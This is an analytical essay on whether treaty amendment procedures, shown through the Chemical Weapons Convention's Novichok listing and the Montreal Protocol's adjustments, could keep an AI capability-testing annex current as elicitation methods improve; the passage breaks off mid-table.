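# How long simplified treaty amendments take, compared with how fast AI elicitation improves

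## AI testing annexes, simplified amendment and elicitation

An international agreement on AI capabilities would commit states to keep AI models below a stated level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted some and campaigners are asking for one. Member states would need a written test to tell whether a model is below that level. AI tests become less accurate as people learn to get more out of the same models, and treaties are slow to change. Whether an agreement could keep its test current depends on how quickly states can amend it compared with how quickly people get better at drawing out what models can do.

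### From a limit to a test

Treaty drafters can limit the inputs used to train a model or the capabilities it ends up with. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, limits inputs by banning any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. Such a cap is easy to write down, but Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it will not halt progress, because better data and algorithms keep raising what the same computation can achieve. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the international debate on "red lines" for AI as focused instead on capabilities, with developers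 having to show that a model lacks a forbidden capability before it reaches the market.

To show that a model lacks an ability, people must first agree on what would count as having it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with signatories around the world, asks for clear and verifiable thresholds, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the existing definitions as largely qualitative or capability-based. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the AI developer Anthropic, one of whose thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two governments could interpret "significantly" differently in good faith, so that one would clear a model the other wanted banned. The review found only one threshold with a number,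 for the acceleration of AI research, and Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure it.

A treaty needs fixed tasks, a scoring rule and a threshold score. Finke, writing about the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, observes that making a condition unambiguous generally makes it less accurate. The same should hold for a limit. A score on a hundred tasks is a proxy for danger that can become less accurate even when everyone agrees on the score.

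Such a test is long and technical when written out in full, and treaty drafters usually put such material outside the main text. The technical parts of the 1974 Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), an International Maritime Organization (IMO) treaty, are in its annexes, as IMO's *Conventions* explains. Scher and colleagues likewise leave much detail to annexes. They compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency rather than in the treaty. The better reason to use an annex, though, is that the test will need to change. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, concludes that AI agreements will have to adapt to technical breakthroughs. Much of that adaptation would happen in the testing annex, the part of the agreement that sets out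 how testers measure a model against the limit.

### One model, three scores

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show the most it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: prompting the model to plan or to break up a task, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Much of this runs through a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a control loop. A run-time budget caps the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time or money the model may use on one task.

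A hypothetical agreement, with invented figures, forbids the release of any model that can solve 50 or more of 100 secret hacking tasks. Its annex prescribes a bare scaffold with a command line, a budget of 1 million tokens per task and a single submitted answer. A company submits Model A for testing.

| Conditions of the test | Tasks that Model A solves | Outcome under a limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
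| Annex as written: bare scaffold, 1 million tokens, one answer | 38 | Release allowed |
| Bare scaffold, 10 million tokens, one answer | 46 | Release allowed |
| Better scaffold with notes and repeated answers, 10 million tokens | 57 | Release forbidden |

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, have not changed, so the same file is lawful in the first row and unlawful in the third. A criminal who obtained it would not keep to the annex's scaffold, so the third row is closer to the danger that worried the drafters. Scaffolds sometimes differ this much in practice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best outside scaffold had an advantage of almost 40% over a minimal one on a software benchmark in late 2024, with signs of convergence since. This is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, which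 anyone with a better harness or more computing power may exceed, and asks developers to disclose the conditions of the evaluation.

### New models and better elicitation

Suppose that a year later the company submits Model B, which solves 55 tasks under the unchanged annex. The test still works, because B is more capable than A, its score shows this, and the limit applies. Progress of this kind, however fast, is not evidence that the annex is out of date.

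The move from 38 to 57 is a different matter. It is a fixed-model gain: the rise in one model's score when its weights stay the same and only the elicitation changes. Write $S(m, e)$ for the score of model $m$ under elicitation $e$, with $e_0$ for the elicitation in the annex and $e^*(t)$ for the best available at time $t$. The difference between the models is $S(B, e_0) - S(A, e_0)$, here 17 points. The shortfall of the test on Model A is

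$$S(A, e^*(t)) - S(A, e_0),$$

here 19 points. Noise aside, the shortfall cannot be negative, because the annex's own method always remains among the methods available. An annex with outdated elicitation therefore errs in one direction: it clears models that it should have stopped. Headline figures for AI progress tend to mix the two quantities, since a new model often arrives together with a new scaffold and a larger budget, and they say little by themselves about how fast an annex ages.

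*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed budget can understate the capabilities of newer models by more than it understated those of their predecessors. An annex can therefore become outdated because new models arrive, even if nobody has improved a scaffold.

Post-training, meaning any training after the main pre-training run, such as fine-tuning, makes it harder still to separate elicitation from changes to the model. A tester may fine-tune a model to bring out an ability it already has. This is a form of elicitation, but it changes the weights, so the result is no longer strictly the same model. Scher and colleagues classify post-training as a training run and set a separate cap on it. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models does not cover prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. They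 recognize that a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better on some critical measure, and they want a technical body to watch for this.

### Three ways to change the annex

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties largely leaves states to agree on their own procedure for amending a treaty, as the commentary *Article 39 General rule regarding the amendment of treaties* explains.

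A treaty without a special clause is amended by ratification. Each state formally approves the change, often in parliament, and then sends its acceptance to the depositary (often the UN Secretary-General), which keeps the treaty and notifies its parties. According to ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, an amendment requires the same formalities as the original treaty and, if the treaty sets no other rule, the consent of all the parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has its own rule for ordinary amendments, which is nearly as strict. In the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), every state that voted for the amendment must ratify or accept it.

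Some of this delay is useful, since states can pass the laws they will need before they commit themselves. But an amendment may never get enough acceptances. According to IMO, its early conventions usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, and none of the amendments to the 1960 SOLAS Convention adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. Even when an amendment succeeds, it does not bind a party that does not join it, under Article 40(4) of the Vienna Convention (reproduced in IHRDA's case-law database). For an AI agreement, that could mean two testing annexes in force at once, and a company with a model like A could have it tested in whichever country's annex suited it better.

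A simplified amendment changes a treaty annex without requiring each party to ratify the change. In its best-known form, tacit acceptance, a competent body adopts the text and the change binds the parties on a set date unless enough of them object first. A party that does nothing therefore accepts the change, so inaction no longer blocks amendments as it does under ratification. For most of the SOLAS annexes, the waiting time is two years from when the parties receive the text, though a committee may shorten this to as little as one year. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

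An objection can also exempt only the state that makes it. A draft clause that Bangladesh submitted in a UN Environment Programme negotiation would let a party notify the depositary that it cannot accept an annex, or a change to one, and withdraw that refusal later. The other parties can go ahead, but states end up with different obligations, as they do under ratification.

Simplified routes are usually restricted by subject matter. The CWC opens its route for annex changes "only to matters of an administrative or technical nature" and excludes some provisions entirely, including certain definitions for challenge inspections. A larger token budget seems technical on its face, but the home government of the company behind Model A could argue with some force that it is a change of substance. Together with a new scaffold, the larger budget turns Model A from a lawful product into a banned one,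 exactly as a lower limit would. The CWC avoids this dispute for its Annex on Chemicals by sending all changes to that annex through the simplified route, whatever their nature. Drafters of an AI agreement could do the same for the testing annex, and probably should, because otherwise the first important update would begin with a dispute about procedure.

The remaining design lets a technical body decide. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a Coalition Technical Body sets the methods for its own model tests and may update them. Its head can also change computing thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council starts with the United States and China as its two members, each with a veto. An earlier version, Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, required a majority vote of the council instead.

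This could cut the wait to days. But most parties would be bound by a test they had no vote on, and Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The body would also need staff who can interpret model evaluations. Scher and colleagues mention that their draft could borrow the CWC's lighter procedure for technical changes, so the designs can be combined.

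### The dates that measure delay

Six dates make procedures as different as these comparable:

1. *Triggering event*: something happens that shows the annex needs changing, for example a published scaffold that lifts an old model over the limit.
2. *Proposal*: a party or a treaty body formally submits the text of a change.
3. *Adoption*: the competent body approves the text.
4. *Notification*: the depositary sends the approved text to the parties, which in many treaties starts the time for objections.
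5. *Binding effect*: the change binds the parties under international law.
6. *Application in national law*: testers and companies in a given state have to follow the new text.

Not all treaties fit the list neatly. The Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* records that the head of the CWC's organisation sent the 2018 proposal on Novichok nerve agents to all parties before anyone had decided on it. Such early circulation does not count as notification here. The last two dates may coincide. Kiribati's chemical weapons act, published in PacLII's database of Pacific law, defines the convention to include any amendments that become binding "from time to time", so the definition covers later amendments without a new act. Where national law has no such clause, a legislature or ministry may have to act first.

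Latency is the time from proposal to binding effect. It excludes the time governments take to notice a problem and raise it, which depends more on politics than on procedure, and it excludes national law, which differs between states. Even so, it may be longer than the figures organisations give for themselves. IMO reports that amendments under tacit acceptance generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, but does not say when the count starts. If it starts at adoption, the time spent in committee between proposal and adoption has to be added.

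Protocol age is the time between the end of evidence collection for a testing annex and a test run under that annex. Suppose experts finish collecting evidence on 1 January 2027, a state proposes a new annex on 1 July 2027, the annex binds the parties on 1 January 2029, and a laboratory tests a model under it a year later. The latency, from proposal to binding force, is 18 months, but the protocol age is 36 months. The laboratory is therefore testing a 2030 model with scaffolds and budgets from 2026.

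Whether a testing annex's prescribed elicitation stays close to the best available depends on the latency and on how much improved elicitation raises a fixed model's score over the same months. If it added 2 points a year, the official test in this example would understate the model's score by 6 points, and a modest allowance would cover the error. At 10 points a year, the error would be 30 points, and a model that solved 25 tasks in the official test could solve 55 for someone using the best elicitation available.

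## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Novichok listing, 2018–2020

After an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, states used the simplified procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) for the first time to change its list of controlled chemicals. The new entries became binding in June 2020, 600 days after three governments proposed a change and 826 days after the attack. The case is a fair guide to what might happen to an AI testing annex, because the list is technical, the treaty deals with weapons, and a major power objected.

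The convention bans chemical weapons and binds 193 states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees it. The Annex on Chemicals sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three schedules, with the strictest controls on Schedule 1. As the magazine Arms Control Today explained at the time, the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, and listing a chemical adds declaration and verification duties. The schedules are therefore closer to a testing annex than to the limit, since inspectors use them to know where to look.

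### The steps of Article XV

Paragraph 5 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out the steps of the simplified route:

1. A party sends the proposed text, with supporting information, to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat). The Director-General promptly passes it to all parties, to the Executive Council and to the depositary.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates what it would mean for the convention and sends the result to the parties and the Council.
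3. Within 90 days of the same starting date, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends that the parties adopt or reject the proposal.
4. The parties have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If nobody does, the recommendation takes effect, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a seat, decides at its next session.
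6. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change, which binds all of them 180 days later unless the Council has recommended or the Conference has decided on a different period.

A single objection ends approval by silence under the CWC, a much lower threshold than under SOLAS. But the objection has weaker effects. It moves the decision to the Conference, which can outvote the objector by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The objection neither defeats the proposal nor exempts the state that made it. This is an advantage for an AI agreement, because all parties end up with the same test.

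### From Salisbury to the new schedule

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. The proposal went through the following steps.

| Date | Event | Days from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 226 before |
| 16 October 2018 | Joint proposal | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General's evaluation | 59 |
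| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts the change | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | Change binds all parties | 600 |

Laboratory work explains little of the 226 days between the attack and the proposal. OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) refers to two reports, dated 12 April and 4 September 2018, on visits that confirmed the identity of the unlisted chemical. The first report provided an official identification 39 days after the attack, and the three governments made their proposal 187 days later. In the meantime, a second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, led to a death.

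After the proposal was submitted, the participants used nearly all the time allowed. The Director-General finished the evaluation one day early, and the Council made its recommendation on the ninetieth day. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), the meeting opened at 10:08 and closed at 12:43. Russia then waited 85 days before objecting. Drafters who set a maximum period for a procedure should probably expect states and officials to use nearly all of it.

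The Council adopted its recommendation by consensus, but Russia "disassociated itself", a way of putting disagreement on record without blocking the decision. The Russian state news agency TASS reported the complaint that the proposal did not cover the whole range of such agents. In April the Foreign Ministry went further. Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* quotes it as calling the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and one of the listed chemicals "theoretical". (The magazine dates the objection to 10 April. The daily conference reports of the CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental groups, have 9 April. Either date falls within the 90 days.)

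Because of the objection, the proposal went to the Conference, whose next session opened on 25 November. Article XV allows a shorter final period, but nobody set one, so the standard 180 days applied, counted from the Director-General's notice of 10 December 2019. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, issued its notice 135 days later, on 23 April 2020, according to the status list in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. If the 180 days had run from that notice, the change would have become binding on 20 October 2020 instead of 7 June. A treaty can avoid this kind of delay by choosing carefully which office's notice starts the period.

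### Russia's proposal and the package

Russia formally made its own proposal on 29 November 2018, 44 days after the joint one. It covered five families of chemicals and, like the joint proposal, included the agent the attackers used in Salisbury. Shulgin (2019), Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, claimed in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* that his country had started work on additions to the schedules as early as May 2018, when the Director-General sent a request to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board.

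OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019) gives 30 November as the day the Secretariat received Russia's proposal. Counting from that date, the evaluation took exactly 60 days and the Council met on day 87. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reports that many delegations were content with four of the families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. The Secretariat shared that doubt, according to an article summarised in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019), which urged Russia to withdraw that part. The Council voted on the proposal on 25 February 2019 and did not adopt it.

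Article XV provides for a Council recommendation to adopt or to reject, but it has no rule for what the Council did, which was to vote down a motion to adopt without recommending rejection. The Secretariat informed the parties of the outcome the next day, and the 90 days for objections began. In a note of 27 March, published by OPCW (2019), Russia protested that the Council had not done what the convention required because it had never recommended rejection.

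Russia had a point about the wording, and it mattered because if the vote counted as a recommendation to reject, the Russian proposal would have been rejected after 90 days unless a state objected. Burundi objected on 9 April, the same day Russia objected to the joint proposal, and both proposals then went to the Conference. An AI agreement that copies Article XV should say what happens if its council cannot agree on any recommendation, since a dispute over a token budget or a scaffold could easily end that way.

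The two sides negotiated during the wait. Documents from June to August 2019 record Russia's consultations with the three other governments and the Secretariat. On 24 September, Russia submitted a modified text that took account of the Director-General's evaluation. Three days later it circulated a consolidated list and asked the Conference to treat the two proposals as "a package", as OPCW's *Note Verbale 1868 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2019) shows.

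The modified text was only 64 days old when the Conference adopted it. The decision, printed in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), cites no evaluation later than that of the original Russian proposals. The parties had thus changed a proposal midway through the process without restarting it. Restarting could have added another 90 days before the Council and 90 more for objections.

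The adoption itself took a few seconds. No delegation asked to speak, and the chair passed both proposals with one strike of the gavel, to applause, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

### The price of the objection

Had no party objected to the joint proposal, the Council's 90 days, the parties' 90 days and the final 180 days would have added up to

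$$90 + 90 + 180 = 360 \text{ days}.$$

Without the objection, the parties would have approved the change by silence on 14 April 2019, and with immediate notification it would have bound them from 11 October 2019. It actually took effect 240 days later. Of those days, 227 passed between the end of the objection period and the Conference's decision, and the other 13 passed before the notification was sent. Notification might have taken some of those 13 days anyway, so the objection delayed the change by between 227 and 240 days.

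The parties gained two things from the delay. One was a wider list, though it grew by less than the number of Russian families suggests. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) has four new entries. Two are the families in the joint proposal, which were broad enough to include two of Russia's remaining four groups as examples. The other two, a single further compound and a group of chemicals called carbamates, came from Russia alone. The disputed fifth family is not on the list.

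The three proposers also got consensus, which was rare at the OPCW in those years. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference had needed a vote to empower the organisation to identify who was behind chemical attacks, and the review conference that November ended without an agreed report. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Chemical and biological security threats*, describes the continuing dispute over the June decision as a source of high institutional stress. At the session that adopted the new schedule, the United States called for a roll-call vote on the budget. The proposers might well have won a vote on the Novichok agents too, but Russia would then have been bound by a list it had called unscientific, and the OPCW relies on each party to declare its own facilities.

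Whether the consensus was worth the 240-day wait depends on what would have happened at an earlier meeting. Once Russia had objected, the talks added no time, because they fitted into the months before the annual session, and it was the wait for that session that caused the delay. Article XV requires only a decision at the "next session", and the special session of June 2018 shows that the Conference can meet between its regular dates. An earlier meeting could have saved several months, but it would have come before Russia's modified text of September, and the parties might then have had to choose between a vote and no decision.

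The same calendar could have made things worse. If an objection arrives just after an annual session, the wait for the next one is close to a year, and the total is then about

$$90 + 90 + 365 + 180 = 725 \text{ days},$$

plus the time to send the notification. A testing annex with the CWC's procedure would therefore have a latency of roughly one year if nobody objected and up to about two years if somebody did, assuming that everyone used the full periods and the Conference decided at the first opportunity.

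### Application in national law

The new schedule bound all parties on 7 June 2020. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains that parties had to review their own laws and adopt the changes through their constitutional processes. They had to report transfers of the newly listed chemicals between states from the first day, but the first declaration to cover those chemicals, on activities planned for 2021, was not due until 2 October 2020. The first on past activities was due on 31 March 2021.

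Inspectors who found work with the new chemicals before that March deadline would generally note it for future monitoring, with no legal consequences for the state at that stage. The deadline fell 897 days after the joint proposal, so the interval from proposal to routine checking was about 1.5 times the latency.

Some governments began to prepare well before the changes became binding. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) asked companies to comment on the proposed additions by 13 September 2019, more than two months before the Conference adopted any changes. China's industry ministry published a revised draft of its own list on 9 January 2020 and took comments until 10 February, according to the trade publication ChemLinked (2020). India's Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers (2020) issued a notification on 12 May that changed the list in the country's chemical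 weapons law from 7 June, the day the treaty change took effect. India could do this quickly because the law allows the government to amend that list without a new act of parliament. Finland had also timed its amended law to start on the day an earlier change to the convention became binding (OPCW 2000).

Canada's treaty series lists the changes as "in force for Canada" on 5 February 2021, 243 days after they took effect for every other party, even though Canada was one of the three countries behind the joint proposal. Article XV does not account for the delay, since it makes a change binding on all parties at the same time, and the Director-General told the Conference that no party had to take any step with the depositary. The treaty series includes no explanation. The date probably marks the end of some step in Canadian law or administration, in which case it concerns national application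 and does not change the 600-day latency. Anyone who collects treaty dates from national sources could easily mistake such a date for the date a change took effect under the treaty.

### The delay before a proposal

The convention came into force on 29 April 1997, so the Annex on Chemicals went more than 21 years without a proposal to change it. In early 2019 the Director-General told the Council that the two proposals were the first requests to change the annex, and when the Conference adopted them he called it the first update in the annex's history, as Kimball reported in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Parties had already used the same procedure twice to change the Verification Annex, which governs inspections. A change in 1999 concerned transfers of saxitoxin, a poison on Schedule 1, and another, to the part on chemical weapons production facilities, took effect in January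 2005, according to the United Nations' *Addenda to Statements of Treaties and International Agreements*.

The Soviet Union developed Novichok agents during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Russian weapons programme and became a whistleblower, described two families of them. His memoir, which included chemical structures, came out in 2008, about ten years before the Salisbury attack. The article summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation places the Salisbury agent in one of those families.

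Part of the explanation is that governments had little legal need to act, since the general ban already covered these agents. Another part is that only parties can propose changes under Article XV, so neither the Director-General nor the Scientific Advisory Board can make a formal proposal, however strong the evidence. A proposal must also include the information needed to judge it, which then goes to every party. A government that knew how these agents worked may not have wanted to share that knowledge with 192 others. The attack gave several governments a political reason to act and left much less to keep secret.

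Some states want police forces to stop using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and the argument over this has gone on for nearly as long. The Scientific Advisory Board was advising on these chemicals in 2003, and Australia wrote an influential paper on them in 2014. In November 2019 Australia, Switzerland and the United States were still preparing a draft decision. The dispute is about what the convention's exception for law enforcement means, and the draft's sponsors wanted a statement by the Conference, not a new entry in a schedule. Even so, it shows how long a known technical issue can go without a formal decision.

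The Novichok update added four finished toxic chemicals to Schedule 1 but did not change the schedule's list of precursors, the chemicals from which such agents can be made. The article in the Center's summary recommended a thorough study of the Novichok agents' key precursors to see whether the schedules needed further changes. The UN's status list records no change to the annexes after 2020. The list is undated, but it must be from June 2022 or later because it uses the spelling "Türkiye", which the UN adopted that month. It covers only approved changes, so a proposal that failed or is still under discussion would not appear.

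In an AI agreement with the same rule, even a published breakthrough in elicitation would not start the amendment process until a government proposed a new annex. The government best placed to propose one might be the one whose companies had the most to lose from a stricter test, or whose experts had found the new method and preferred to keep it secret. If drafters also let the agreement's technical body propose annexes, the first step would no longer depend on a government's interests, but the steps after it would still take 360 days.

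## Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten those controls by a decision called an adjustment, which binds all of them without ratification and gives them no right to object afterwards. The adjustments with known dates took at least 14 to 16 months from proposal to binding effect. That is longer than the 360 days in which an uncontested change can be approved under the CWC, but shorter than the 600 days that the Novichok listing took.

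### The procedure in Article 2(9)

Article 2(9) of the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties change how much of a listed substance countries may produce or consume, and by when. They may also change a substance's ozone-depleting potential, a figure for the damage it does compared with the same mass of a reference chemical. Since 2016 the article has also covered some global warming potentials. The parties use the same procedure to change a measurement, such as an ozone-depleting potential, as they do to change a policy, such as a production limit. Changes to the CWC's Annex on Chemicals also all go through a single procedure.

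The steps are short:

1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that is to decide on it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may adopt the proposal by two thirds of the votes, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.
3. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, communicates the decision to the parties "forthwith".
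4. The decision binds all parties six months after that communication, unless it sets a different date.

An adjustment can substantially change the treaty's requirements. The original treaty required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then the standard refrigerants. According to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, the 1990 adjustments turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 adjustments moved the date up to 1996.

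The parties must base adjustments on scientific and technical assessments, which expert panels write every four years. This could seriously delay adjustments on a fast-moving subject, although one assessment can support several decisions: the parties adopted adjustments in 1995, 1997 and 1999. An AI agreement with the same rule would need far more frequent assessments, because a test's protocol age includes the age of the evidence.

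The double majority gives developing countries and developed countries each a veto as a group. An AI agreement could divide its members into those with leading AI developers and those without. Neither group could then impose a test on the other, and no single government could hold up an update the way Russia did for about eight months by objecting under the CWC.

If $n$ is the time in months from the start of the meeting to the depositary's communication, the shortest normal latency is

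$$6 + n + 6 = 12 + n \text{ months}.$$

The wording of the clause on dates does not prevent the parties from choosing an earlier date, so an adjustment could in principle bind them little more than six months after the proposal. It could also take much longer, about 26 months, if a government just misses the deadline for a meeting. The parties normally meet once a year, so the government would have to wait about 18 months for the next meeting, then two months for the communication and six more for the change to take effect. An extra meeting could shorten the wait, and the parties held extra meetings in 2004 and 2005 to settle exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide.

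### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest in Quito in 2018. The dates are most complete for the 1995 Vienna meeting. According to the depositary's notice in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the adjustments were adopted on 7 December 1995 and notified on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes became binding on 5 August 1996. The notice for the next round, in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), is similarly complete.

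*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the dates when the London round was adopted and became binding. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives the date when the Copenhagen round became binding, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2008) gives the date for the 2007 round.

Dates in italics below are calculated from the two six-month periods in Article 2(9). A calculated proposal date is the last day the secretariat could have sent out the proposal, so the true latency may be longer than the figure in the final column.

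| Meeting | Proposal | Adoption | Notification | Binding effect | Days from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | *27 December 1989* | 29 June 1990 | *7 September 1990* | 7 March 1991 | 435 |
| Copenhagen | *23 May 1992* | 25 November 1992 | *22 March 1993* | 22 September 1993 | 487 |
| Vienna | *5 June 1995* | 7 December 1995 | 5 February 1996 | 5 August 1996 | 427 |
| Montreal | *15 March 1997* | 17 September 1997 | 5 December 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 447 |
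| Beijing | *29 May 1999* | 3 December 1999 | *28 January 2000* | 28 July 2000 | 426 |
| Montreal | 14 March 2007 | 21 September 2007 | *14 November 2007* | 14 May 2008 | 427 |
| Quito | *5 May 2018* | 9 November 2018 | Unknown | *9 May 2019 or later* | 369 or more |

The figures vary little because the treaty fixes most of the time an adjustment takes. Most of the variation comes from the depositary, which must communicate the decisions "forthwith" and took between 54 and 117 days to do so. The head of the OPCW took 13 days to send the corresponding notice on Novichok. If the depositary had been as fast, every adjustment with a known date would have become binding between 41 and 104 days sooner.

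In Vienna the parties used the clause on dates to allow more time for their change to Annex E, which covers methyl bromide. The change became binding on 1 January 1997, almost five months after the rest, and lowered the chemical's listed ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6. The known dates include no case of the parties using the clause to speed up a change.

In the 1997 entry, a heading above the notice marks the adjustments as "not in force for the United States", although Article 2(9) makes them binding on all parties. The remark probably refers to an amendment announced in the same notice, which needed ratification.

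The table leaves out proposals that failed. In December 2005, for example, the parties put off a European proposal to adjust the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries. Article 2(9) sets no deadline for a decision, so the 14 to 16 months apply only to proposals that the parties adopt at the first meeting.

### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. They do less damage to the ozone layer, but they still deplete it and also warm the climate. The treaty already required developed countries to phase them out by 2030 and developing countries by 2040.

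Around 2001, observers noticed that HCFC production in India and China was following the earlier path of CFCs. The idea of a faster phase-out came up then, but developing countries strongly opposed it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). Production in developing countries kept growing, which IISD links to unintended incentives from the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon-credit scheme under the Kyoto Protocol.

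The United States submitted its proposal on 14 March 2007, three days before the deadline for the September meeting. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Montreal Protocol Amendments* lists four elements that parties could consider together or separately: a phase-out ten years earlier, new interim cuts, an earlier baseline, and priority for the most damaging HCFCs. Eight other countries submitted five more proposals. *HCFC Phase Out* (2007), a briefing by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, called the total of six "unprecedented".

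About 900 people came to Montreal for the meeting. All parties could state their positions on the HCFC decision in an open session on Monday, and a small group of them then negotiated it behind closed doors from Tuesday to Friday. They disagreed most about money and the baseline, the level of use from which cuts are measured. The United States suggested the years 2008–2009. Many developing countries preferred 2009–2010 or later, which would give a growing industry a higher starting point. Early on Friday evening, the negotiators agreed on the later baseline combined with larger cuts for developing countries. The parties adopted the result the same evening, and the president closed the meeting at 10:54 pm.

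The old limits on consumption come from the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 and the Vienna adjustments:

| Limit on HCFC consumption | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, 2010 | 65% cut | 75% cut |
| Developed countries, 2015 | 90% cut | 90% cut |
| Developed countries, 2020–2030 | 0.5% of baseline, to service existing equipment | 0.5% of baseline, for servicing |
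| Developing countries, freeze | 2016, at the 2015 level | 2013, at the average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Developing countries, interim cuts | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Developing countries, 2030–2040 | Frozen at the 2015 level | 2.5% of baseline on average, for servicing |

Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the decision moved both final dates forward by a decade. This changed little in practice for consumption in developed countries, since the old schedule already allowed them almost nothing after 2020. It affected their production more, because the treaty had previously only capped it. The largest changes were for developing countries, which had faced no interim cuts.

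China, the largest producer and the main opponent of a faster phase-out, agreed to the decision in return for commitments on funding and access to alternatives. The parties promised that the treaty's Multilateral Fund would cover all the extra costs of compliance for developing countries. Russia, which could not draw on the fund, said it would find the schedule difficult but did not actively oppose it. The voting rule may have helped, because a country that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain. But the money probably mattered more, and an AI agreement might need a comparable offer, such as help paying for larger tests.

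The decision became binding on 14 May 2008, 427 days after the American proposal. This delay did little harm, because the first new limit applied to 2010 and developing countries had until 2013 before their freeze. Ozone negotiators set limits years ahead, so a year of procedure falls within the notice that industry needs anyway. A testing annex has no lead time to absorb the delay, because laboratories keep testing new models with the old method until the change becomes binding.

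### The same meetings, with ratification

The parties can also amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it. At four meetings they adopted adjustments and an amendment together. The comparison is unusually fair because the same governments acted in the same week, and only the legal route and the content differed. The times below run from adoption to first binding effect.

| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendment | Parties to the amendment in September 2007, out of 191 |
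|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months (August 1992) | 186 |
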